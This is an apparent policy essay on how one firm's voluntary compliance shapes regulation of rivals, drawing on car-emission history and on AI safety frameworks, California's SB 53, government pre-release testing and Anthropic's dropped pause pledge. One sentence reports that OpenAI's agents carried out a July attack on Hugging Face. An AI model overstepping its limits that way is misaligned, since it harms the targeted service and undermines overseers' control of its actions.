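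To gain from a rule, a leader needs its rivals' costs to be higher than its own, but not so much higher that the regulator gives up on the rule. California's cleaner-gasoline standard, which state regulators adopted in 1991, may be an example. According to Denicolò, the industry association opposed the standard, but the oil company Arco had developed a cleaner gasoline in the 1980s and asked the state to base the standard on that fuel. A later study found that the industry became more concentrated after the rule, which suggests that Arco may have gained from its rivals' higher costs.

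Another oil company, Unocal, told the state in June 1991 that refiners could reduce emissions fairly cheaply by changing certain properties of gasoline. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) reports that Unocal did not mention that it had applied for a patent. Five months later, the state adopted a standard that overlapped with key parts of the patent. Unocal announced in 1995 that it would collect royalties, and courts allowed it to charge refiners that infringed the patent 5.75 cents a gallon. The change may well have been as cheap for Unocal as it claimed, but the regulators had not learned what it would cost Unocal's rivals, which had to pay for the patent as well.

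One large AI developer's compliance can show that writing incident reports is manageable for another, but it is weak evidence of how much openness would harm that rival. The two companies probably need similar amounts of staff time to write a report. But a company whose models rarely cause trouble has little to disclose, while its rival may have to describe several embarrassing failures.

### The ratchet effect

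If a company shows that it can meet a standard cheaply, the regulator may raise the standard. If its rivals can comply just as cheaply, the company then pays more and gains no advantage. In that case, it would do better to hide its ability or not develop it.

*Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) applied this argument to carmakers. According to Puller's summary, it treats the industry as a single decision-maker facing a regulator that doesn't know how much the industry could achieve and can't commit to a future standard. In this model, the industry invests too little in cleaner technology because visible progress would bring stricter rules.

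In Puller's model of competing companies, the regulator announces a standard, companies invest in ways to meet it more cheaply, the regulator revises the standard, and the companies then sell their products. Investing helps a company by cutting its own costs and making a stricter rule for its rivals more likely. But the company has to pay for the research and meet any stricter rule itself, and rivals may copy some of its work. The table gives the results for one set of assumptions.

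| Market | Can the regulator commit to the first standard? | Investment in cleaner technology (index) | Pollution cost per unit that the final standard removes | Share of the possible benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Yes | 0.12 | 90% | 98% |
| One company | No | 0 | 77% | 83% |
| Two competitors | Yes | 0.10 | 98% | 100% |
| Two competitors | No | 0.08 | 97% | 99% |

A monopolist invests nothing if it expects the regulator to revise the standard, but two competitors invest almost as much as they would if the standard were fixed. This is because if one held back, the other could invest and use the resulting stricter rule against it. Neither invests, however, if the technology is so easy to copy that at least 80% of each company's progress passes to the other.

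A bigger cost advantage doesn't always help the leader. In Puller's model, if the rival's costs are only somewhat higher, the regulator eases the standard to keep the market competitive, so the leader has little reason to invest. If they are much higher, the leader invests heavily, and the strict standard that follows drives the rival out. If they are higher still, the regulator doesn't regulate. Puller warns that the results depend on his assumptions, so the thresholds shouldn't be applied to a real industry.

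### Voluntary action that prevents or weakens a law

Companies may also comply early to avoid a law. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett argue that because campaigners have to spend money and effort to get a law passed, the remaining improvement may not be worth pursuing if companies clean up enough by themselves.

Suppose campaigners value a law at 10, and lobbying costs them 4 and succeeds half the time. On average they gain 5 − 4 = 1, so they lobby. If companies voluntarily provide 3 of the 10, a law would add only 7. Lobbying would then be worth 3.5 on average and still cost 4, so the campaigners would not lobby. The companies would have avoided a 50% chance of a strict law by making a small concession.

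*A Rent-Seeking Model of Voluntary Overcompliance* reaches a similar result for one company facing an environmental group. The group lobbies less after the company's concession, and society is better off. The company still does less than would be best for society. Puller notes that Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found evidence consistent with their theory in data on toxic chemical releases.

A single AI developer would find it hard to prevent a law by reporting voluntarily. The government would learn nothing about rivals' models from that developer's reports, so campaigners would still have most of their reasons to lobby. Voluntary action by the whole industry would be a more serious obstacle to legislation.

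A leading company that expects a law may instead try to weaken it. In *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming* (2000), Stefan Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell consider a regulator that is about to set a minimum quality standard. A strict minimum forces rivals to improve, which normally pushes the leader to improve too so that it stays ahead. But if the leader has already committed to a certain quality, for example by building a factory, it can no longer respond. The regulator then gets less benefit from a strict minimum and sets a lower one.

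It can be hard to tell these motives apart. Denicolò notes that companies exceeded existing standards before Congress passed an appliance-efficiency law in 1987 and tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, but that they may have been preparing for rules they expected. A company's lobbying is a better clue, because a company that hopes to burden its rivals may ask for a strict rule, which one hoping to prevent regulation would not do. The chemical company DuPont, for example, supported international limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, and invested more than $400 million in replacements, while smaller producers were far behind.

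### Car emissions in the 1960s and 1970s

American car-emission limits offer a test of these theories, because some companies met standards that others called unworkable. California wrote the demonstration effect into law by allowing the state, from 1963, to require exhaust controls on new cars within a year of certifying that practical systems were available at a reasonable cost. *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979) reports that carmakers said in March 1964 that they could not install such controls before the 1967 model year. In June the state certified four devices, three of them from independent suppliers. In August the carmakers announced that they could control exhaust emissions on 1966 models using their own methods.

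In 1970 Congress set much stricter national limits. Carmakers had to cut hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions by at least 90% from 1970 levels by the 1975 model year, and meet a strict limit on nitrogen oxides a year later. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could delay the limits by one year if, among other conditions, effective technology was not available. One carmaker's success in meeting the limits could therefore weaken its rivals' case for a delay.

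#### Honda's engine and the 1973 delay

In December 1972 the EPA certified that a Honda engine met the original 1975 limits without a catalytic converter, a device that turns exhaust pollutants into less harmful gases. Four months later the agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, still granted a delay in those limits.

Ruckelshaus gave his reasons in *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works, 1973). He accepted that some alternative engines could meet the limits, but nobody in the proceedings seriously claimed that the industry could meet basic demand for new cars in 1975 without making about as many conventional engines as before. A federal appeals court had also told him that wrongly refusing a delay was riskier than wrongly granting one.

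Ford and Chrysler had licences to make Honda's engine, according to Dexter, but they would have needed time to refit their factories. Honda had proved only that its own cars could comply, not that the largest carmakers could switch by 1975 at an acceptable cost. The engine also had trouble meeting the strictest nitrogen oxide limit.

Ruckelshaus replaced the old limits with stricter interim ones, which in California were tight enough to require converters on all new passenger cars. California accounted for about a tenth of national sales, so carmakers could learn to mass-produce converters without risking a nationwide shortage of cars.

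In Denicolò's model, the regulator must either bind everyone or do nothing. In the worked example, a regulator that could first learn the true cost from a trial would impose the rule only if the cost was 2. It would gain 3 in 40% of cases, or 1.2 on average, so a trial would be worth running if it cost less than 1.2.

Ford and Chrysler then asked Congress to freeze the 1974 limits for several years, but General Motors, which had spent an estimated $215 million developing converters, testified that the converters were ready. Its support fits the theory of raising rivals' costs, but Dexter also points out that converters would improve the poor fuel economy of its cars. Congress sided with General Motors on the interim limits.

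#### Volvo's converter and the 1977 compromise

Before Volvo became a leader on emissions, it was the first company to ask the EPA for a delay, in March 1972. By 1976 it had worked with its suppliers on a three-way converter, which also removes nitrogen oxides. California's Air Resources Board published test results for four of the cars that June.

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
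|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo test cars, adjusted for 50,000 miles of wear | 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.17 |
| Original goals of the 1970 law | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.40 |
| Federal limits in 1976 | 1.50 | 15.0 | 3.10 |

The results came out while Congress was considering postponing the strict limits until 1985 and perhaps dropping the nitrogen oxide limit. A year earlier, President Ford had asked Congress to extend the current limits from 1977 until 1981, according to the White House's *Press Conference of Frank Zarb* (1975). California's governor now wrote to Congress supporting a gradual return to the original goals by 1981.

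Rival carmakers objected that Volvo's results would not carry over to their own cars. They said the system needed expensive fuel injection and that Volvo had shown it working only with a four-cylinder engine, while many American cars had six or eight cylinders. They also feared a shortage of rhodium, a rare metal in the converter. Some of these objections were fair in 1976, but by the end of the decade carmakers were selling six- and eight-cylinder cars with three-way converters.

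In 1977 Congress restored the original limits on hydrocarbons, starting in 1980, and on carbon monoxide, by 1982. It relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile, almost six times what the Volvos had emitted. Dexter places the result between California's proposal and what the industry had hoped for. Volvo's cars probably made it harder for Congress to abandon the nitrogen oxide limit, but Congress still did not hold every carmaker to what Volvo had achieved.

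Dexter attributes Volvo's investment to its need to protect its American sales while Swedish wages and the Swedish currency were rising. Volvo therefore had a reason to build the system even if it led to no rule for its rivals. This made the cars better evidence that the technology worked, since Volvo was not simply paying to influence Congress.

#### Did carmakers hold back?

The carmakers' behaviour also fits the ratchet effect. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the major American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring to delay pollution controls. They settled without admitting wrongdoing. Officials at Engelhard, a converter supplier, later claimed that Chrysler had dropped Engelhard for publicly contradicting the carmaker about what converters could do. Chrysler said it had changed suppliers for economic reasons.

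Congress set a hydrocarbon limit for 1975, but repeated delays pushed it back to 1980, which rewarded carmakers that were not ready. The delays don't prove that companies were hiding what they could do, because a carmaker with a real technical problem would also have asked for them.

Foreign competition made it harder for the American companies to jointly hold back. In early 1975 a General Motors vice president called the three-way converter "a theoretical possibility". By early 1978 the company had decided to fit it to all its American cars from the 1981 model year. Dexter thinks that without foreign producers, perhaps nobody would have shown that the system was practical to mass-produce, and Congress might have weakened the standards further. This supports Puller's argument that competition reduces the ratchet effect.

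Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how the EPA carried out its own assessments of the technology between 1972 and 1975, so it did not have to rely only on what companies chose to show it. Any one company can gain less by complying early or by holding back when the regulator can find out more for itself.

### Which outcome to expect

| Outcome | When to expect it |
|---|---|
| The regulator imposes the practice on rivals | It was unsure about the cost and close to acting, rivals' costs resemble the leader's, and the leader would not have complied if the cost were high |
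| The regulator delays the rule or tries it on part of the market | The practice works, but rivals would need time or different equipment to adopt it |
| The regulator drops the rule or makes it easier | Rivals' costs are so much higher that the rule would damage competition |
| Companies hide what they could do | The regulator can tighten the rule at will, and there is only one company, companies act together, or rivals can copy any progress |
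| Voluntary action prevents a law | Most of the industry takes part, and campaigners find the remaining improvement too small to fight for |
| The final standard is weaker | The leader commits itself to a moderate standard before the regulator decides, and can't easily change course |

A basic reporting rule for large AI developers comes closest to the first row, because the work is similar across companies and the leader has little to gain by misleading the regulator. The ratchet effect is also a risk, since legislators can add to a reporting law and one developer can easily copy another's reporting process. The effects of a rule requiring long waits or expensive safeguards would be harder to predict, because developers' costs would differ more and a company that asked for such a rule might mainly want to slow down its rivals.

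## Has one AI developer's compliance led to rules for the others?

In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models. California now requires Anthropic's largest rivals to publish one too, and New York will do so from January 2027. This is the best example so far of one AI developer's voluntary practice becoming a rule for others. Pre-release testing by the US government has spread from two companies to five, but no American law requires it. Stationing outside evaluators inside a developer has mostly been promised rather than done.

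| Practice | First adopters | Rivals that followed | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024; others after the Seoul summit | EU Code of Practice (2025), SB 53 (2026), RAISE Act (2027) |
| Pre-release testing by the US government | OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | None |
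| Outside evaluators inside the company | Anthropic, promised in September 2026 | OpenAI, promised the same month | None |

### From Anthropic's policy to state law

Under a responsible scaling policy, an AI developer commits in advance to safeguards that become stricter as its models become more capable. Amodei (2023), in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, credited the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, with first suggesting such policies. Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its policy on 19 September, and Amodei said it was the first major AI company to publish one. Under the policy, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, Anthropic would not release it or train a more powerful one until certain safeguards were in place.

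In June 2023, Anthropic told the US Commerce Department in its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* that it hoped to "set an example for other industry actors". At the AI Safety Summit that November, Amodei called the company's Responsible Scaling Policy a "prototype" for regulation. He hoped governments would build testing and auditing rules from the best parts of each company's policy, rather than write Anthropic's text into law.

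OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and xAI, promised to publish frameworks by February 2025. By early 2026, 11 companies besides Anthropic had adopted such frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

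Companies did not always keep up their voluntary reporting. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information about the model's safety tests, and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Companies had promised the Biden White House they would publish reports on all significant new models. Some people argued that the promise set no deadline, so Google may not have broken it. But for weeks outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested the model at all.

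Legislators had begun to act by then. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required a safety protocol, less than five months after Anthropic published the first version of its policy. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill but signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, two years and ten days after the policy was published. In the EU, companies that had signed the Code of Practice were expected to follow it from August 2025, according to Kodama and Chen.

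### Did lawmakers rely on the example?

The clearest evidence is in the findings of California's SB 53. In the text that AGORA reproduces, legislators stated that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the use and publication of frameworks as "an industry best practice". They concluded that reporting had to become mandatory because some developers' reports were inconsistent or insufficient. This is close to the argument for a demonstration effect, in which leading companies show that a practice works and the law then requires it of the rest.

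Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, made the same argument. His office's press release, *What They Are Saying*, says that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field". KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* quotes him as saying that Anthropic had shown "it's possible to lead on both responsible practices and product performance". Wiener had reason to be generous to a company that supported his bill, but a first mover would hope to prove that point.

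The law's wording also resembles Anthropic's policy, which had sorted models into tiers and matched safeguards to each. The law requires each large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds", and the safeguards it applies as a result.

However, the legislators credited the major developers as a group, and Wiener's office named Meta, Google and OpenAI alongside Anthropic. That makes sense if legislators wanted to know how much of a burden the rule would be for every developer. If only Anthropic had complied, the reason might have been something unusual about Anthropic, but four competitors were unlikely to share it. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says that the bill drew inspiration from SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the report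 of the governor's expert working group. It does not list any company's policy as a source.

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 too late for the endorsement to have influenced the bill's text. Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, and the state senate passed an earlier version by 37 votes to none. Anthropic (2025) endorsed it on 8 September, three days after the last amendments. The endorsement may have had more influence on Governor Newsom, who had vetoed the previous bill, because a leading Californian developer was now supporting this one.

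Anthropic (2026) says that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks, and that the principles behind these frameworks helped inform SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code. Anthropic has an interest in claiming this influence. More independent support comes from a commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, who thought Anthropic had presented its policy misleadingly but still called the policy "likely a substantial catalyst" for similar ones at other companies.

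### Other explanations

Other developers might have written frameworks without Anthropic's example, because they faced the same pressures. In July 2023, two months before Anthropic's policy, the White House had secured joint safety promises from seven companies. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* acknowledges that the British government was also pressing developers to adopt such policies. These pressures explain why several companies published something within a year, but they are a weaker explanation for why the companies chose a similar structure of thresholds and matching safeguards. The companies could, however, have taken that structure from the Alignment Research Center.

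Legislators may also have copied each other. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says that SB 53 mirrors the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature had already passed. New York then amended its act to match California's, cutting the maximum fine by 90%, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Illinois later used most of the same definitions. The state laws are therefore closer to one case than to three. Copying explains how the rule spread between states better than anything companies did, though it doesn't explain where the first draft came from.

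Legislators may also have cut the rules back until they required little more than leading companies already did. The committee's analysis lists the changes that Wiener made to SB 53 to meet objections. They included:

- dropping independent audits;
- cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million;
- raising the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million;
- removing contractors from the whistleblower protections;
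- keeping assessments of internal use confidential.

The remaining requirements were close to existing practice. Anthropic said that they would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. If so, legislators could see from the leading developers' example how much they could require without serious opposition. That example also limited the requirements, since legislators dropped the audits that companies were not yet commissioning.

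This explanation is compatible with a demonstration effect, since a legislature unsure what a rule would cost will find it easiest to require something that several companies already do. But it makes the effect less impressive, because a law trimmed to match existing practice mostly prevents backsliding and makes lagging companies catch up. Legislators were willing to go at least a little further, because SB 53 added some duties that companies had not shown to be workable, such as reporting incidents to the state within 15 days and sending officials summaries of risks from internal use.

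Anthropic's policy probably made these laws come sooner and gave them their form. A law requiring some kind of safety plan was likely anyway, given the alarm after ChatGPT and the EU's plans to regulate. Without a tested policy to follow, lawmakers might have set technical standards, as SB 1047 partly did, or required less.

### Government testing before release

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to receive their major new models before and after release. NIST, the institute's parent agency, described the agreements as the first of their kind in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

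The timing suggests a motive besides setting an example. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted that the agreements came during a growing push for regulation, including SB 1047, which California's legislature passed that week. A company that feared a mandatory rule could hope that voluntary testing would make the rule seem unnecessary. Neither company is known to have given this reason, and Anthropic had asked for mandatory outside testing a year earlier.

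Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to government testing 20 months after OpenAI and Anthropic did. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the new agreements in May 2026, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that they built on the 2024 agreements. Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments. The three companies could see that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing models and winning customers while government staff tested their products.

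The earlier agreements therefore provided a template and some reassurance. They were probably not the main reason to sign, since the administration had already planned such testing and the alarm over Mythos had made it urgent. A company that held out in May 2026 would also have been the only one of the five to refuse. The first movers' effect is hardest to separate from government pressure when the government wants the practice and can reward or punish companies that have not yet adopted it.

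The five companies accepted the same kind of voluntary arrangement, but it hasn't become a legal requirement in the United States. Outside testing has gone further in Europe, though not through these arrangements. Kodama and Chen explain that companies that have signed the EU Code must have independent evaluators test each new frontier model, unless it is at least as safe as an earlier one. The Code recommends giving these evaluators, who don't have to work for a government, at least 20 business days before release.

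### Evaluators inside the company

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. Later that month, both companies and four others signed a White House accord that also calls for an outside auditor or evaluator.

This practice seems to have spread the fastest of the three, but it is the weakest evidence for a demonstration effect. A promise doesn't show a practice's drawbacks. Rivals and officials will learn those only after evaluators have spent months inside a developer, seen its unreleased work and perhaps disagreed with its managers. The accord doesn't require the evaluator to work on the premises. The idea was also at least two years old, since Wasil, Smith and colleagues had proposed resident auditors in 2024.

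The July attack on Hugging Face could explain both companies' promises and the accord. OpenAI in particular had reason to reassure officials because its own agents had carried out the attack. Anthropic's commitment may still have influenced what OpenAI offered, since Altman agreed to match a specific measure rather than propose his own.

### Which rivals do the rules reach?

Meta joined the Seoul commitments and published a safety framework, but in July 2025 it refused to sign the EU Code, and it did not change its mind even though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

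Meta still had to comply with the Act after refusing to sign the Code, because the Act is law. If the duties had come only from the Code, they would not have applied to Meta.

| Rival | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | Pre-release testing by the US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Same duties as Anthropic | Signed | Since 2024 |
| Google | Same duties | Signed | Since May 2026 |
| xAI | Same duties | Signed the safety chapter | Since May 2026 |
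| Meta | Same duties | Refused, but the Act applies | Not among the five companies that take part |

The SB 53 column assumes that each company has trained, or begun to train, a model above the law's computing threshold.

Business groups objected to the law's lighter treatment of smaller developers. In a joint letter that the committee's analysis reproduces, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that small companies could also build dangerous models, and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Risk does depend on the model rather than the company's revenue, but removing the revenue test would also have extended the heavier duties to young companies that compete with the groups' larger members.

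### The pause pledge

The most important counterexample is Anthropic's own change of policy. The company initially promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if it could not provide them. It removed that promise in February 2026. Williams and Freund report that the main reason was concern that less careful developers might take the lead if Anthropic slowed down while its competitors did not.

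A developer can sincerely want a rule that it is unwilling to follow alone. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year to run, and a developer values the added safety at $15 million. If every developer uses the safeguard, each comes out $10 million ahead. If only one uses it and loses $20 million in sales to rivals that don't, that developer ends up $10 million behind.

Under the new policy, Anthropic keeps its existing safeguards whatever its rivals do. It now recommends some stronger measures for the whole industry, such as protecting model weights from theft by foreign states, without promising to adopt them alone. Williams and Freund point out that earlier versions of the policy already let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without similar ones. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they think the change mattered less than it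 seemed. But they report that some people lost trust in the company because it had let them believe the pledge was firmer.

Anthropic had expected that when a model reached one of its thresholds, the company would add safeguards and use the test results to convince rivals and governments to do the same. In its account of the new policy, it admits that this mostly failed because the results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models had appeared by the time the studies ended.

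The difference between this failure and the success of published frameworks fits the signalling theory. Anyone can read a framework and see that the developer that published it is still in business. It is much harder to show that a costly safeguard was necessary, and a rival that doubts the danger has little reason to copy it.

SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its pause pledge. Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic had said the law would stop developers from quietly abandoning their transparency practices as competition intensified. The law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but Anthropic had put its legal commitments in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. It could therefore drop the pledge without changing the framework it uses to comply with the law. Anthropic did announce and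 explain the change openly, and it now publishes a risk report every three to six months.

Rivals could copy the retreat as easily as they copied the original policy. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their commitments without publishing more in return. One provision of the new policy works against this by committing Anthropic to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

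### Company support for binding rules

Anthropic has asked for binding rules since at least June 2023. In its submission to the Commerce Department, it proposed that companies disclose their evaluation methods and results, register large training runs confidentially with their governments, and let outsiders attack their models before release. Of these proposals, SB 53 contains only the disclosure requirement, in a limited form. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it asked for more detail about tests and for regulators to be able to update the rules. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing.

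OpenAI's support has been more conditional. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. In August 2025 it wrote to Governor Newsom proposing that California treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had done both, so its earlier cooperation would have spared it new duties. The final law was stricter. It lets developers comply through a comparable federal standard only, and only for incident reporting.

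In September 2026, after causing a serious incident, OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation. Without it, each state could have written a different law. A national rule could also replace stricter state ones, so supporting federal regulation doesn't necessarily mean supporting more regulation. Anthropic also prefers a federal standard, but it endorsed SB 53 because it did not want to wait for Congress.

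### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering to pursue regulatory capture, in which a company gets a government to regulate in the company's interest. He also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that was hurting startups. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson later made a similar complaint about AI companies in general.

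In a reply that month, Amodei said that many startups were Anthropic's customers, so it made no sense for the company to harm them. He also pointed out that SB 53 exempts developers with revenue below $500 million from the requirements he had supported. An Anthropic representative quoted by KQED had already anticipated the accusation, and liked the bill's distinction between large and small companies because "we don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition".

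Amodei has the better argument on SB 53. The law's heavier duties fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft already published similar documents, so Anthropic gained little or no cost advantage over them. Reporting duties also do little to raise rivals' prices.

Sacks's claim about responsibility is even weaker. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53. Dozens of other organisations supported it, including labour unions and the University of California, and Anthropic joined them late.

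Critics can also point to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who was one of three leaders of the expert group whose report SB 53 draws on. Anthropic has since announced that he will join the company as chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that a future job influenced the report. It endorsed no bill, and it warned against using company size to decide which developers to regulate, a test that SB 53 includes and Anthropic praised.

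The charge is stronger against stricter rules. Anthropic has used AI classifiers to block help with biological and chemical weapons since May 2025. If a law required every large developer to run similar filters, Anthropic could gain an advantage over competitors that had not built them. The rule might still be good, but legislators would need evidence of its cost from companies that would gain nothing from it.

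### What Anthropic gained and paid

Anthropic's first policy mainly took up senior staff's time. Amodei said that he spent 10% to 20% of his time on it for three months, and that a co-founder spent half of theirs. That adds up to about two months of full-time work for one executive. Security, red-teaming and other teams then had to hire quickly to prepare the safeguards promised in the policy. Anthropic later judged that it had put these safeguards in place at a reasonable cost.

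In return, Anthropic got a law that its existing documents largely satisfied and that its main rivals had to follow. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic argued that without a law, developers with increasingly powerful models would have more reason to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The cases of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 suggest this worry was realistic. The law also made Anthropic's next voluntary step easier, because the company's new risk reports contain much of what California and the EU already ask developers to submit.

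The political harm to Anthropic is harder to measure. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as head of CAISI. He had given up his shares in the company to take the post, according to Tom's Hardware. But the administration was also fighting Anthropic over military contracts, so the company's support for regulation was at most one reason for the administration's hostility.

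OpenAI and Google got almost the same benefits with fewer drawbacks. They could read Anthropic's policy before writing their own, and SB 53 protects them just as well from competitors that would rather disclose nothing. Sacks blamed neither of them for the state laws. A developer that only wants its rivals to face a reporting rule may do better by going second.

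## Do these costs make developers tell less, and which rules lower them?

A developer that expects openness to hurt it can report less, report late, or avoid finding out anything it would have to report. In theory, a regulator could deter this by assuming the worst of any company that stays silent. That works poorly when disclosure itself harms the company or when the regulator can't tell what the company knows, so lawmakers and researchers have looked for rules that make openness less harmful to developers.

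### When silence counts as bad news

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both published in 1981, each showed that a company may gain nothing by keeping quiet. Suppose a regulator knows only that a model's danger score lies between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely, and imposes restrictions that cost the developer $1 million per point. The developer knows the true score and can prove it. If the developer says nothing, the regulator at first assumes the average, 5.

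Every developer with a score below 5 then gains by revealing it. Once they do, the regulator knows that the silent developers score between 5 and 10, and assumes 7.5. Developers between 5 and 7.5 now gain by disclosing too, which raises the regulator's estimate for the rest to 8.75. This continues until only a developer with a score of 10 has no reason to disclose. Economists call this process unravelling.

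Unravelling requires four conditions:

- the company can prove what it reveals;
- disclosure costs the company nothing;
- the regulator knows that the company has the information;
- the regulator treats silence with enough suspicion.

If disclosure costs $2 million in staff time, leaks and bad publicity, developers with scores above 6 stay silent. The regulator correctly assumes that silent developers average 8. A developer with a score of 7 could therefore save $1 million in restrictions by disclosing, but disclosing would cost it $2 million.

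Silence is also safer when the regulator can't tell whether a developer has run a test. A developer that says nothing may be hiding a bad result or may have no result, so the regulator can't assume the worst. Ronald Dye analysed this problem in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). The table applies both problems to the same example.

| Cost of disclosing | Chance, in the regulator's view, that a developer has not tested | Share of developers with a result that stay silent |
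|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| $1 million | 0% | 20% |
| $2 million | 0% | 40% |
| None | 20% | 31% |
| None | 50% | 41% |

In every row, the developers that don't report are the ones with the most dangerous models. A regulator that relies on voluntary reports will therefore hear mostly from the companies with the least dangerous models.

People may also be too trusting when information is withheld. Alan Mathios studied salad dressings in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000). Before the United States required nutrition labels, the low-fat dressings carried them voluntarily, while most of the fattier ones did not. When labels became compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost market share, so shoppers had apparently not realized that a missing label was a sign of high fat. AI regulators are probably more suspicious than shoppers, but AI systems are harder to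 judge.

### Why a duty to report can discourage testing

If a government requires developers to disclose all their safety test results, they have less reason to look for problems. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, warn that such a legal duty may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

Suppose a developer in the example has not yet tested its model, and the regulator assumes a score of 5 for any company that says nothing. If disclosure is voluntary, a test is worth an average of $1.25 million to the developer. Half the time the score will be below 5, and the developer can reveal it and save $2.5 million on average. The other half of the time, it can keep quiet and lose nothing. If disclosure is mandatory, the test is worth nothing on average, because bad results cost the developer as much as good results save it. Steven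 Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite set out a formal version of this argument in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985).

The incentive not to test is stronger if governments react more to alarming results than to reassuring ones. Suppose a test has a one-in-five chance of triggering a restriction that costs the developer $50 million, while an untested model faces no restriction. If the developer must disclose the result, running the test has an expected cost of $10 million, on top of the price of the test itself.

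AI developers also have good reasons to test. They want to find flaws before their customers do, and investors and business customers expect testing. A reporting duty is therefore more likely to make developers test less thoroughly than to make them stop testing. A developer could run a quick test of biological knowledge instead of a long laboratory study, or make little effort to bring out abilities that a model doesn't show at first. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this from an honest choice of method.

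Companies may do little testing when a law requires them to report risks but rarely to test for them, as happened in American chemical regulation. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, companies had to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about evidence that a chemical posed a substantial risk, but they generally did not have to test a new chemical before selling it. In *Chemical Regulation* (2005), the US Government Accountability Office reported that only about 15% of companies' notices about new chemicals included health or safety test data. The reporting duty is only part of the reason, since many new chemicals sell too little to cover the cost of extensive tests.

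Companies did not always report what they knew, either. In 2005 DuPont agreed to a $16.5 million settlement over the EPA's claims that it had failed to report evidence about PFOA, a chemical used in making Teflon. Some of the evidence dated from 1981. DuPont did not admit liability.

California's SB 53 has some of the same weakness, because it leaves developers to choose their own tests.

### What AI developers have kept back

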